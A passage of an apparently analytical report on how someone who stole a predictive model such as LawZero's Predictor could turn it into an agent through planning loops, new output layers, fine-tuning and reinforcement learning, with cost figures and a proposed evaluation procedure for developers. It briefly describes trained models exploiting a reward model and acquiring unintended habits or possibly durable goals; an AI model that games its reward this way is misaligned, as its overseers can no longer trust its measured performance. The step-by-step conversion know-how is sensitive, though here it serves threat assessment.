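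A weaker penalty allows larger gains. With b = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the two models would reach success rates of more than 99 percent and about 2 percent. As b approaches zero, success becomes nearly certain on any task that the original model had some chance of completing.

But the formula only gives the best possible end point, and training can't reach it without finding successes to reward. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47 percent chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a million, the chance falls to 0.006 percent, so almost every batch contains only failures and gives the model nothing to learn from, whatever the penalty.

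A thief can make successes easier to find by splitting the task. Suppose a task has three stages and the model gets through each one 1 percent of the time, so it completes the whole task once in a million tries. If a program can check each stage separately, the model can practise each one at a 1 percent success rate. Raising each stage to 60 percent would raise the whole task to about 22 percent. Training on examples before RL also helps, because it may turn a one-in-a-million task into a one-in-a-hundred task. Senghaas and colleagues trained on examples first, and they also sorted problems by how often the model solved them, discarding results from problems it always solved or always failed.

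### What RL did to a base model

DeepSeek tested how far RL can go without examples. It trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and logic problems. It used fixed rules to reward the model for answering correctly and for separating its reasoning from its answer. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0 percent, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model how to check its work.

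The base model was a favourable starting point. It already solved about one AIME problem in six, so successes were easy to find. *DeepSeek-R1* also notes that the base model's training text included a lot of mathematical reasoning and some web pages with answers written by other AI models. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent on a Chinese competition held after the base model's data was collected.

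R1-Zero's skill was narrow. DeepSeek-V3 is an assistant that the company made from the same base model by more conventional training, and a comparison shows where RL helped:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 1134 | rating 1444 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
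| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

V3 had training in following instructions that R1-Zero never received, so the low scores don't mean that RL damaged the model. They do suggest that a thief who rewarded only mathematics would get a model that was good at mathematical problems but a poor assistant. The full DeepSeek-R1 added examples and more RL, which raised the Aider score to 53.3 percent and the software-repair score to 49.2. Even then, the company said R1 could not use tools such as search engines. It had held back from large-scale RL on software tasks because testing each attempt took too long.

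### How little of the network has to change

RL can have a large effect by changing very few numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) chose a few random directions in which to shift a language model's original weights, and trained only how far to shift them in each direction. With 13 adjustable numbers, the whole update fits into 26 bytes.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. Before RL, it averaged 40.3 percent on six sets of mathematics problems. After RL, it averaged 50.1 percent with 13 adjustable numbers, 53.2 percent with 196, and 55.2 percent with all of its weights free to change. So 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full gain, and 196 gave 87 percent.

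Training on examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning (RL) did to reach the same performance. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 91 percent after RL adjusted 13 parameters, and 83 percent after training on examples adjusted the same number. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on examples has to learn the writer's phrasing along with the method, while a pass-or-fail reward gives it at most one bit of information per attempt, which is only about whether the attempt succeeded.

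The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain, because the paper gives a starting score of 76 percent in its text and 88.2 percent in a table. The result also comes with conditions. The models had already learned to follow instructions, the tasks were all mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models. Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. Morris and colleagues offer one theory for why so little is enough: the knowledge was already in the weights, and RL mainly changed the style, for example by encouraging longer answers. (Researchers dispute whether RL in general adds ability or brings out what is there.)

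Larger Qwen models needed fewer adjustable numbers to get close to the full gain. If that holds for a large stolen model, one person could do the training and send others an update shorter than a typical sentence. Morris and colleagues saw a 4 percent improvement on GSM8K even with a single adjustable number, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has since adopted their method. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model whose weights have barely changed still behaves much as before. Training a small update saves memory, but computation does not fall in proportion, because the thief still has to run the whole model for every attempt.

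### What the training costs

DeepSeek has published figures for both training stages of the same model. Pretraining, the original predictive training, took 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the assumed rental price of $2 an hour, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1-Zero's RL ran for just over eight days on 512 chips. It took 101,000 chip-hours and cost about $202,000, or 3.8 percent of the pretraining cost. All of R1, including R1-Zero and creating the examples, cost $294,000.

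Other published RL runs have cost roughly as much. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the RL stage of MiniMax-M1 as taking three weeks on 512 chips and costing $530,000.

These figures leave out failed experiments, staff and preparation. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the making of an open model, reports that the team tried four candidate settings in parallel when training on examples. Each ran on 256 chips for 36 hours, and evaluating and combining the results took another 12 hours. Someone who knew the right setting in advance would have needed a quarter of the computing. A thief without experience would probably waste more than an established laboratory.

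Outside teams have carried out conversions on this scale. Prime Intellect used 512 chips over two months for both stages of INTELLECT-3, including experiments. If the chips had run continuously, that would be about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at DeepSeek's assumed price, though these were newer chips that may cost more to rent. In training, the model practised repairing software for up to 200 steps at a time and was rewarded according to each software project's own tests. It beat Z.ai's assistant version of the same base model on all six published tests, including a programming test where it scored 69.3 percent against 61.5. Those tests cover reasoning and short programs, so they provide little evidence of how well INTELLECT-3 works as an agent. But they do show that the original developer has no great advantage in training its own base model further. Prime Intellect has also released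 its training code and practice tasks.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming software company Cursor, provides better evidence on agents. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then used RL in a close copy of its own product. Cursor tested the model on CursorBench, which is built from its engineers' real work. The tasks typically require changes to 181 lines of code and come with short, vague descriptions. The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent on CursorBench, and from 47.3 to 61.7 percent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

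Kimi K2.5 could already act as an agent, so Cursor's result is evidence about improving an agent rather than making one from a pure predictor. Part of the gain may also come from Composer 2 having trained with the same tools that Cursor used in testing. Cursor doesn't give a total cost, but the scale of its equipment suggests that it was large. The training ran in several regions at once, and each cluster of practice machines could manage hundreds of thousands of isolated computers on which the model could try out code.

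### What different budgets would buy

R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts, at an average of roughly four cents each. These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many attempts a thief could afford and, from that, the thief's chances of finding a success.

With $5,000, a thief could pay for about 130,000 attempts at R1-Zero's average cost. If the model completes a task 1 percent of the time, that would yield about 1,300 successes, plenty to learn from. If it completes the task once in a million tries, the thief would have only about a 12 percent chance of seeing even one success. A thief with little computing power would therefore do best with a narrow task that the model can already sometimes do and that a program can check. Training on public examples of actions would widen the range of tasks. Senghaas and colleagues trained a model of only four billion parameters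 to search the web for answers to difficult questions, using 884 recorded examples and then a short RL run, though that model could already follow instructions.

The stolen model's size determines the minimum hardware needed to fine-tune it. Copying a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 may be easy, but at one byte per parameter it takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs additional memory. A small prototype would not pose this barrier.

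At the other extreme, a well-funded company or a state could spend as much on RL as on pretraining. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, this would be about 26 times R1-Zero's RL budget and would allow about 140 million attempts. Even if the model succeeded at a task only once in a million attempts, it would succeed around 140 times without any improvement from training. More training seems likely to help for some time, since INTELLECT-3's rewards were still rising when its run ended.

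Long tasks use up such a budget quickly. If one attempt at a software project uses a hundred times as much of the budget as one attempt at a mathematics problem, the 140 million attempts shrink to 1.4 million. Tasks in the physical world are harder still, because nobody can build a factory a million times to find out which plans work. A rich thief would gain the most on tasks that a computer can both run and check, such as programming. For other tasks, the thief would have to train the predictor in a simulation, and how good the resulting agent was would depend on how good the simulation was.

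Stealing the weights saves the cost of pretraining, which is most of the total when RL spending is low. A thief who spent $202,000 on RL would avoid a $5.3 million pretraining bill, or 96 percent of the combined cost. If RL cost as much as pretraining, the theft would save only half. So when a developer's rivals have large RL budgets, guarding the base weights protects a smaller share of the total investment, but that share is still worth millions.

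### From scoring statements to writing actions

All of these models could write before RL began, whereas LawZero's Predictor returns one number per query. A thief could use it to generate text through yes-or-no queries, as described earlier, and apply RL to the results. But each token, a word or piece of a word, takes about 17 queries. DeepSeek's training examples for R1 average about 5,400 tokens, so one attempt of that length would take about 91,000 queries, or two and a half hours at ten queries a second. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait but require just as much computation.

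Replacing the part of the network that produces the output would be faster. The new layer would give a score for each possible next token, as a language model does, and the rest of the network would keep what it had learned. In a network as wide as INTELLECT-3's with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this layer would have about 410 million parameters, or 0.4 percent of the total. Assran and colleagues made a similar change when they froze their video encoder and trained a new predictor on top of it for the robot arm.

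The 13-number result does not apply to this step, because a new output layer starts untrained. The thief would have to train it on ordinary text and examples of action before RL had any successes to reinforce. Prime Intellect's first round of examples came to about 217 billion tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, training on that much text would take about 39,000 chip-hours, or $78,000. A good Predictor might need much less text, since it would already have learned a lot about what people write, or it might need more if its inner layers are badly suited to producing text. Nobody has tried the conversion, so this is only a rough estimate of the extra cost.

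The Explainer would be an easier starting point, because it already generates statements. Bengio and colleagues compare its output to a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. A thief who had both models could train the Explainer to propose actions by rewarding the proposals that worked, and use the unchanged Predictor to evaluate them. The trained Explainer would also supply the list of options that a planning loop lacks. A developer could make this route harder with little effort by storing the two sets of weights separately.

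The thief could also leave the stolen model unchanged and train a different one. They could run a slow system built around the Predictor, keep the records of its successes, and train an open-weight agent on them. DeepSeek's tests suggest that this can work well. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 when trained on R1's examples, but only 47.0 percent when trained with large-scale RL instead, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. Such an agent would be faster and cheaper to run than the system it learned from, and the thief could pass it on without revealing the stolen weights.

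Where real results take too long, the training program could even reward the agent for plans that the Predictor rates as likely to work. The weakness is that the agent would also learn to produce bad plans that the Predictor overrates. When DeepSeek rewarded answers according to another model's judgement of how helpful they were, the reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics and code partly for this reason. A calibrated Predictor might be harder to exploit, but RL would test it with far more unusual plans than a planning loop would, so the thief would still need to check its ratings against real results occasionally.

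Rewarding the Predictor's forecasts for their effects could make the forecasts dishonest. But the thief can easily copy the model's files, keep one copy unchanged to preserve its forecasting accuracy, and train another to act.

### Lasting goals or only skill

The developer's safety bound does not cover weights that somebody has trained further with RL on outcomes. That training may have added only a new skill, which the model uses when somebody assigns it that kind of task, or it may have added a durable goal, which the model would keep pursuing even when nobody had asked it to and no reward was on offer.

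The RL formula offers some support for the view that training adds only skill. When b is close to zero, the new model's outputs are distributed like the original's successful outputs. This resembles asking an unchanged predictor for the moves of a winning player, except that RL determines success by real attempts, while the query relies on the predictor's own estimates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the hypothesis that a model after RL is still best understood as a predictor that has taken new evidence into account. Under this hypothesis, the model would be predicting somebody who is good at the task, and any goals would belong to that person.

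Training might instead have built a general tendency to look for whatever earns reward. Both kinds of model would behave alike on the training tasks but could differ on new ones, so the formula can't be used to tell which kind training produced. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says that in practice the penalty often has little more effect than stopping training early, and that how the model will generalise is a separate question. DeepSeek's run was also far from the worked example above. Its penalty coefficient was 0.001 rather than 0.2, and the company regularly replaced the original model in the penalty with the latest version, so the total drift could keep growing.

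The published conversions provide only indirect evidence. R1-Zero's uneven scores suggest a set of skills more than a general drive to succeed. Cursor found that its model sometimes picked up unwanted habits during RL, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the command line when it had other tools. When Cursor noticed such habits, it could add rewards to discourage them. These habits show that RL can establish behaviour that nobody intended, but a habit differs from a goal in that it need not adapt when circumstances change.

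Longer tasks give more reason for concern. When Composer 2 runs out of space, it writes a summary of its work, then continues from it. Cursor applies the final reward to the entire chain, including the summaries, so the model learns to pass on whatever will help it succeed later. This skill is useful for any long project, and a system would also need it to pursue a goal of its own over time. Bengio and colleagues think such rewards push models towards having goals. That is plausible, but it does not establish how much RL it takes to produce a durable goal or whether the runs described here produced one.

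Fine-tuning might turn a predictor towards goals even when the update is tiny. A 26-byte update holds only 208 bits, far too few to describe a complex plan, but a model that can predict people already contains detailed knowledge of how they pursue their aims. A small change might be enough to make one of those patterns the default.

The predictor needs only skill for most of what a thief would want, since the scaffold can state the goal in every query. If training left a durable goal in the weights, it would be a risk to the thief as well, because changing the goal in the scaffold might no longer fully redirect the agent.

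## Whether a strong predictor is an unusually good base for agents

A planning loop, a simulated agent, a tool scaffold and fine-tuning all draw on what the predictor has already learned. This suggests the good-base thesis, which holds that if somebody puts the same further effort into two models, the one that predicts better will become the more capable agent. The reasoning is that learning how the world works takes most of the effort of building an agent, and the predictor's developer has already done that work.

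The thesis is that, with the same budget of computing, examples and engineering, somebody can always make a more capable agent from a better predictor than from a worse one.

An evaluator of Scientist AI also needs to compare the Predictor, as a base for agents, with a language model that predicts equally well. Results from language models understate what a thief could do with the Predictor if it is an unusually good base, and overstate it if the Predictor makes the worse agent. The thesis doesn't settle which makes the better agent, because it is only about how well a model predicts, not how the model learned to.

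### Why a capable agent needs a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide range of goals must have a model of the world. Such an agent can't work in the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, by simply reacting to what it senses. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. In each state, an action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer.

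An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe what this agent does when given different goals can then work out the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button starts a machine with an unknown probability p. The agent's goal is to press it ten times and either start the machine at most r times or start it more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of the two. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely, so as r rises from 0 to 10, it switches from "more than r" to "at most r". If it switches at r = 3, then p must lie between about 26 and 36 percent, because only then is the median number of starts three. With 100 presses and a switch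 at 30, the range narrows to about one percentage point. An observer can thus estimate p from the agent's choices alone. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which is why the formula includes δ.

An agent that pursues long goals can usually fail and still need an accurate model. Suppose an action leads to a particular state with probability 0.3. An agent that achieves 90 percent of the best possible success rate on 101-step goals must model this probability to within 6.8 percentage points. An agent that achieves only 10 percent of the best possible rate, but on 1,001-step goals, must model it to within 6.5 points. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model, and that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices.

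They tested the method on a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumption of competence. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the world or choose partly at random. An agent that chooses partly at random must achieve more than half the best possible success rate. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

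The theorem derives a model from an agent, which is the reverse of what a thief has to do. Richens and colleagues point out that planning combines a model with a goal to produce a policy. As in the courier example, someone still has to supply the goal, the planner and the computing power for the planner's search.

The theorem supports the thesis by showing that building a general agent requires learning a world model at some stage. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder. If it is much harder, the developer of a predictor has done only a small part of the work of building an agent. DeepSeek's figures suggest that this part can be large, since its RL cost 3.8 percent as much as pretraining, but they mainly concern mathematics.

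The model also has to be accurate about the things that matter for the agent's task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Improving a Predictor's weather forecasts makes it a better predictor overall without making it a better base for an agent that repairs software. So the thesis can only be true if "predicts better" means predicting the consequences of actions more accurately in the area where the agent will work.

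Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. They show that an agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals in an unchanged environment. LawZero wants the Predictor to learn causal models. If the Predictor does learn them, it could be an especially good base for agents that have to work in unfamiliar conditions.

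### Why similar base models gain different amounts

The thesis implies that two equally good predictors should gain about the same from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL on Countdown. In this game, players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

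Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often before RL began. RL can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts, so there was less for it to strengthen in Llama.

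To test this explanation, they gave Llama the missing habits before RL by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After RL, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. It did equally well when every solution in the examples was wrong, as long as the reasoning showed the right habits. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain.

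Gandhi and colleagues also tested more general material. They had a model rewrite mathematical web pages in a standard format to make two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one with few of them. They continued Llama's predictive training on each set separately and then applied the same RL. The version trained on the habit-rich set performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

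These results count against the simple claim that a stronger predictor makes a better base for agents. Starting scores and model size didn't predict which model would gain more, because the gain depended on how the models tended to write. But Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how well the two models predicted, so Qwen may also have been the better predictor. The experiments cover small models and one number game, and different habits could be useful in other tasks.

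Training in the missing habits was also cheap. At the rate DeepSeek reported for a far larger model, training on 8.3 million tokens would take about an hour and a half on one chip and cost about $3. Preparing the examples would add to the cost, but a thief could use an open-weight model to do it. If a stolen predictor gained little from a first round of RL, the evaluator should not conclude that it is a poor base until somebody has tried training it on a small set of examples like these.

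### Whether RL adds ability or brings it out

If the costly part is already done, RL should mostly make better use of what the base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

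They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems and also tested it on 821 problems that it had not practised:

| RL steps | Practised, 1 attempt | Practised, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
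| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made the model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On new problems, the last 300 steps of RL raised the first-attempt success rate by 3.2 points and lowered the share of problems the model could solve at all by 4.4 points.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families, in programming and in problems with images. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 when it had many attempts, and the version after RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the RL version solved one that the base model had not, but failed on four that the base model had solved. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest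 school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24.

RL training may not improve a model on problems it rarely solves, although the RL formula suggests gains on every problem the base model can sometimes solve. Training learns from only a few attempts at a time. Yue and colleagues used eight per problem, so a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time usually gives it no success to learn from. Changes that help with easier problems may also make its rare solutions to harder ones even rarer.

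A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that training on such solutions can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current RL mostly makes it use its existing ones more often.

Their evidence is strong for the runs they studied, but it doesn't establish a general limit. Success in 256 attempts is only a rough guide to what a model can learn. In the three-stage task described earlier, the model would almost never succeed in 256 attempts, but could succeed about one time in five after practising each stage separately. The base model could already produce every part of the solution, but the combination would look like a new ability. Yue and colleagues rewarded only complete answers to single questions, so their experiments could not have found a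 gain of this kind. They expect that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of feedback might go beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones, can already do so.

The thesis that a strong predictor is an unusually good base for agents doesn't depend on whether RL only brings out abilities the base model already has or can also combine them into new ones. In the first case, the base model limits how good the agent can be, so a thief who wants a better agent has to steal a better predictor. In the second, a better predictor still gives RL more skills to combine. The question matters more for how much work the conversion takes, because if the ability is already in the base model, a thief may be able to use it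 without any training.

For a task that a program can check, the thief could make 256 attempts with the unchanged model and keep whichever passes. In the experiment above, this would solve 67.2 percent of the practised problems, compared with 42.5 percent for a single attempt after the longest RL run. The disadvantage is that each problem could take up to 256 attempts. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, so a run of that size would reduce the total number of attempts only after about 21,000 problems. A thief with a few hundred valuable tasks would therefore do better to skip training, but training would be the better choice for selling an agent to many customers.

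When no program can check the answers, most people cannot use this method, because they don't know which of the 256 attempts to keep. The Predictor may have an advantage over a language model of similar skill, since LawZero wants to train it to estimate whether statements are true. An open-weight model could write the attempts and the Predictor could rate them. Its choices would be imperfect, because the highest of 256 ratings is often too high. But for all six RL methods that Yue and colleagues compared, the base model scored over 40 percentage points higher with 256 attempts than the RL-trained model did with one, so even a moderately good judge could improve results a lot.

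### Why a pure predictor might be a poor base

The writer Gwern argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act also become better at learning and predicting. The simplest argument is that an agent can always choose to just answer questions, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a system that can only answer.

Gwern's more practical argument is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model has to find the temperature above which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With randomly chosen tests, it would need on the order of a thousand. If it could choose each test, it could halve the remaining range each time and finish in about ten. Real problems are less simple, but a model still learns little from many data points because it can already predict them.

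Passively collected records also have gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model that learns from their records may know little about the situations that follow them. A robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, so its records would contain no successes. An agent, by contrast, can try its best idea, learn from the result and try again. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, which reached the level of a professional Go player by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

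*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a similar objection about causes, arguing that nobody can work out what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions, and that a system that only observes will fall behind those that experiment. A reader replied that some assumptions are easy to come by, since causes generally precede effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The author answered that this would produce an index of existing knowledge rather than a scientist.

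The records a predictor learns from include randomised trials and engineering tests, in which people intervened, so it can learn from actions without taking any. It still depends on other people having chosen useful experiments. Bengio and colleagues accept that some work, such as creative thought, may require agency, and they assign that work to the scaffold.

If Gwern is right, a developer who avoids agency will get a weaker predictor for the same money. This would make the stolen weights less valuable, but it wouldn't make them harder to convert. The thief might improve the model quickly by letting it choose its own experiments, because the developer would have left those gains untouched. Some of the choices Gwern lists are also open to a pure predictor. A network can learn which parts of its input to concentrate on, and a training program can select the most informative examples from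 a fixed dataset. Neither requires the developer to reward the model for the effects of its deployed answers. Gwern also writes that the danger of planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well.

Results from language models such as GPT-3 may also apply less well to the Predictor because a model that learns to continue people's writing also learns to take the next step towards their goals. Contextualization is meant to prevent this. Gandhi and colleagues found that a model's writing habits strongly affected how much RL could improve it, and contextualization might remove the habits that made Qwen easy to improve. The Predictor would still need to model these habits to forecast what people write, so a thief might recover them by asking what a careful problem-solver would write next, or with a small set of examples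 like the ones that worked for Llama. Nobody has tried either on a model trained with contextualized data.

The Predictor may also lack practical skills, such as giving a command in the right format or noticing that it has failed. Yue and colleagues mention that open-source projects usually start RL for programming from models that can already follow instructions, because training directly from a base model is often unstable and less effective. In their tests, base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers, although they also gave correct ones with enough attempts. A model that returns only probabilities would start with fewer of these skills than those base models, since it has never produced an answer in words. Recovering from mistakes could be the hardest skill to teach, because published records of successful work often leave the mistakes out.

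### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment compares a predictor trained with LawZero's method to a language model that predicts equally well. The closest experiment is Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of the two sets of web pages, which used the same starting model, the same amount of text and the same RL. But they did not match the two trained models for predictive skill, and both were language models.

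A direct test would train two networks of the same size on the same raw documents, one to continue the documents as written and the other to estimate the truth of contextualized statements. The researchers would score both on questions whose answers neither had seen, including questions about the consequences of actions. They would then choose a saved version of each network so that the two had equal scores. Otherwise, a difference between the agents built from them could simply mean that one network had learned more about the world.

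Both networks would then receive the same output layer for writing text, the same examples of action and the same amount of RL on the same tasks. The researchers should repeat each run several times and record results at several training budgets, because the Predictor might start behind and catch up once it had learned to write commands. They should measure success within many attempts as well as on the first. If the Predictor rarely succeeded on the first attempt but often did within 256, it would already have the ability, and a thief would need only a way to select the right answer.

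Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger versions of each network would test the good-base thesis. If better predictors made better agents in both series, and the two networks made equally good agents at equal predictive skill, the thesis would be right, and an evaluator could treat a Predictor like any language model that forecasts equally well. If the Predictor's agents were consistently worse, the evaluator would need to know how much more a thief would have to spend to bring them level. A gap that $100 of examples could close would offer no protection, but one that remained after the thief had spent as much on RL as pretraining cost would be an obstacle even for a wealthy thief.

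A smaller version of this experiment seems feasible now. Researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, then give that model and a copy without the fine-tuning the same RL and compare the results. But both would have begun as language models, so a small difference between them would not show that a Predictor trained from scratch is as easy to turn into an agent as an ordinary language model.

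## Testing how much agency a given predictor can gain

A developer can measure how much agency a thief could give a particular predictor without settling whether predictors in general make good agents. An evaluator plays the thief and turns a copy of the model into an agent on a realistic budget. The evaluator then does the same with models that anyone can download, on the same budget. The difference between the two results shows how much the thief gains by stealing the model.

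The tasks should be harmless stand-ins, such as repairing software or running a simulated warehouse. These need the same planning, information-gathering and recovery from mistakes as a harmful project, but don't produce dangerous plans. Some tasks should be ones that a program can check and the system can easily retry. Others should allow only one attempt, because good forecasts matter most when trial and error is impractical. The test should exclude questions that only need an answer, since a predictor could do well on them without any agency.

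### The order of the test

1. Fix the thief's budget and skill before seeing any results. The budget should cover computing, data, working hours and failed attempts.
2. Score the bare model on questions about what actions would lead to in the test tasks. This helps the evaluator to tell later whether a failure came from a bad forecast or from the code around the model.
3. Add a planning loop, at first with options that a person has written and then with options from a simulated agent.
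4. Add tools, memory and retries, in a scaffold that keeps earlier observations available.
5. Pair the predictor with the best open-weight agent, which proposes and carries out actions while the predictor ranks them.
6. Fine-tune a copy lightly on public examples of tool use, after giving it a new output layer if it can't write text.
7. Run RL on the copy until the budget runs out.

The steps run roughly from least to most resource-intensive, so the evaluator can stop if an early one settles the decision. Each step should keep whatever worked in earlier steps. After RL, for example, the trained copy can propose actions while an unchanged copy of the predictor evaluates them.

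The same people should then put the same money and hours into the best base model anyone can download. They may use open-weight agents here too, because someone without a stolen model would start from whatever works best. If one team works on the stolen model first, its work on the free one will benefit from what it has learned. Having two teams start on different models and swap halfway would avoid this.

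Evaluators have to judge how capable a thief to assume. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, strong RL skills and the ability to collect specialised data, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Evaluators should also consider much less skilled thieves, because in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that a former AI engineer with no background in biology fine-tuned a biology model with a coding agent's help in one weekend for about $760.

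### Success, time horizon and cost

The share of tasks completed is the simplest measure, but it depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. The time horizon makes results easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, using the times that experts took on each task. The usual way to estimate a horizon is to fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

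where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent horizon, which matters more to a thief who can't afford many failures. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, so a system with an eight-hour horizon would be 80 percent reliable only on two-hour tasks.

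The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted online, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the horizons' estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The ratio between the stolen and free systems' horizons should likewise be more reliable than either horizon, because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double both horizons and leave their ratio unchanged.

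The evaluator can then plot the best capability achieved so far against total cost, with one curve for the stolen model and one for free models. The vertical gap between the curves is the capability the theft adds at a given budget, and the horizontal gap is the money it saves in reaching a given capability. The cost axis should be logarithmic, because the methods range from a few hundred dollars to millions, and much of the gain may come at low cost. According to Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), some methods applied after training improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would, for less than 1 percent of the training cost.

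### Goal-directedness as distinct from skill

An agent can fail because it lacks the ability to do a task or because it doesn't use the ability it has. These two kinds of failure need different responses, so the evaluator should measure goal-directedness as well as success.

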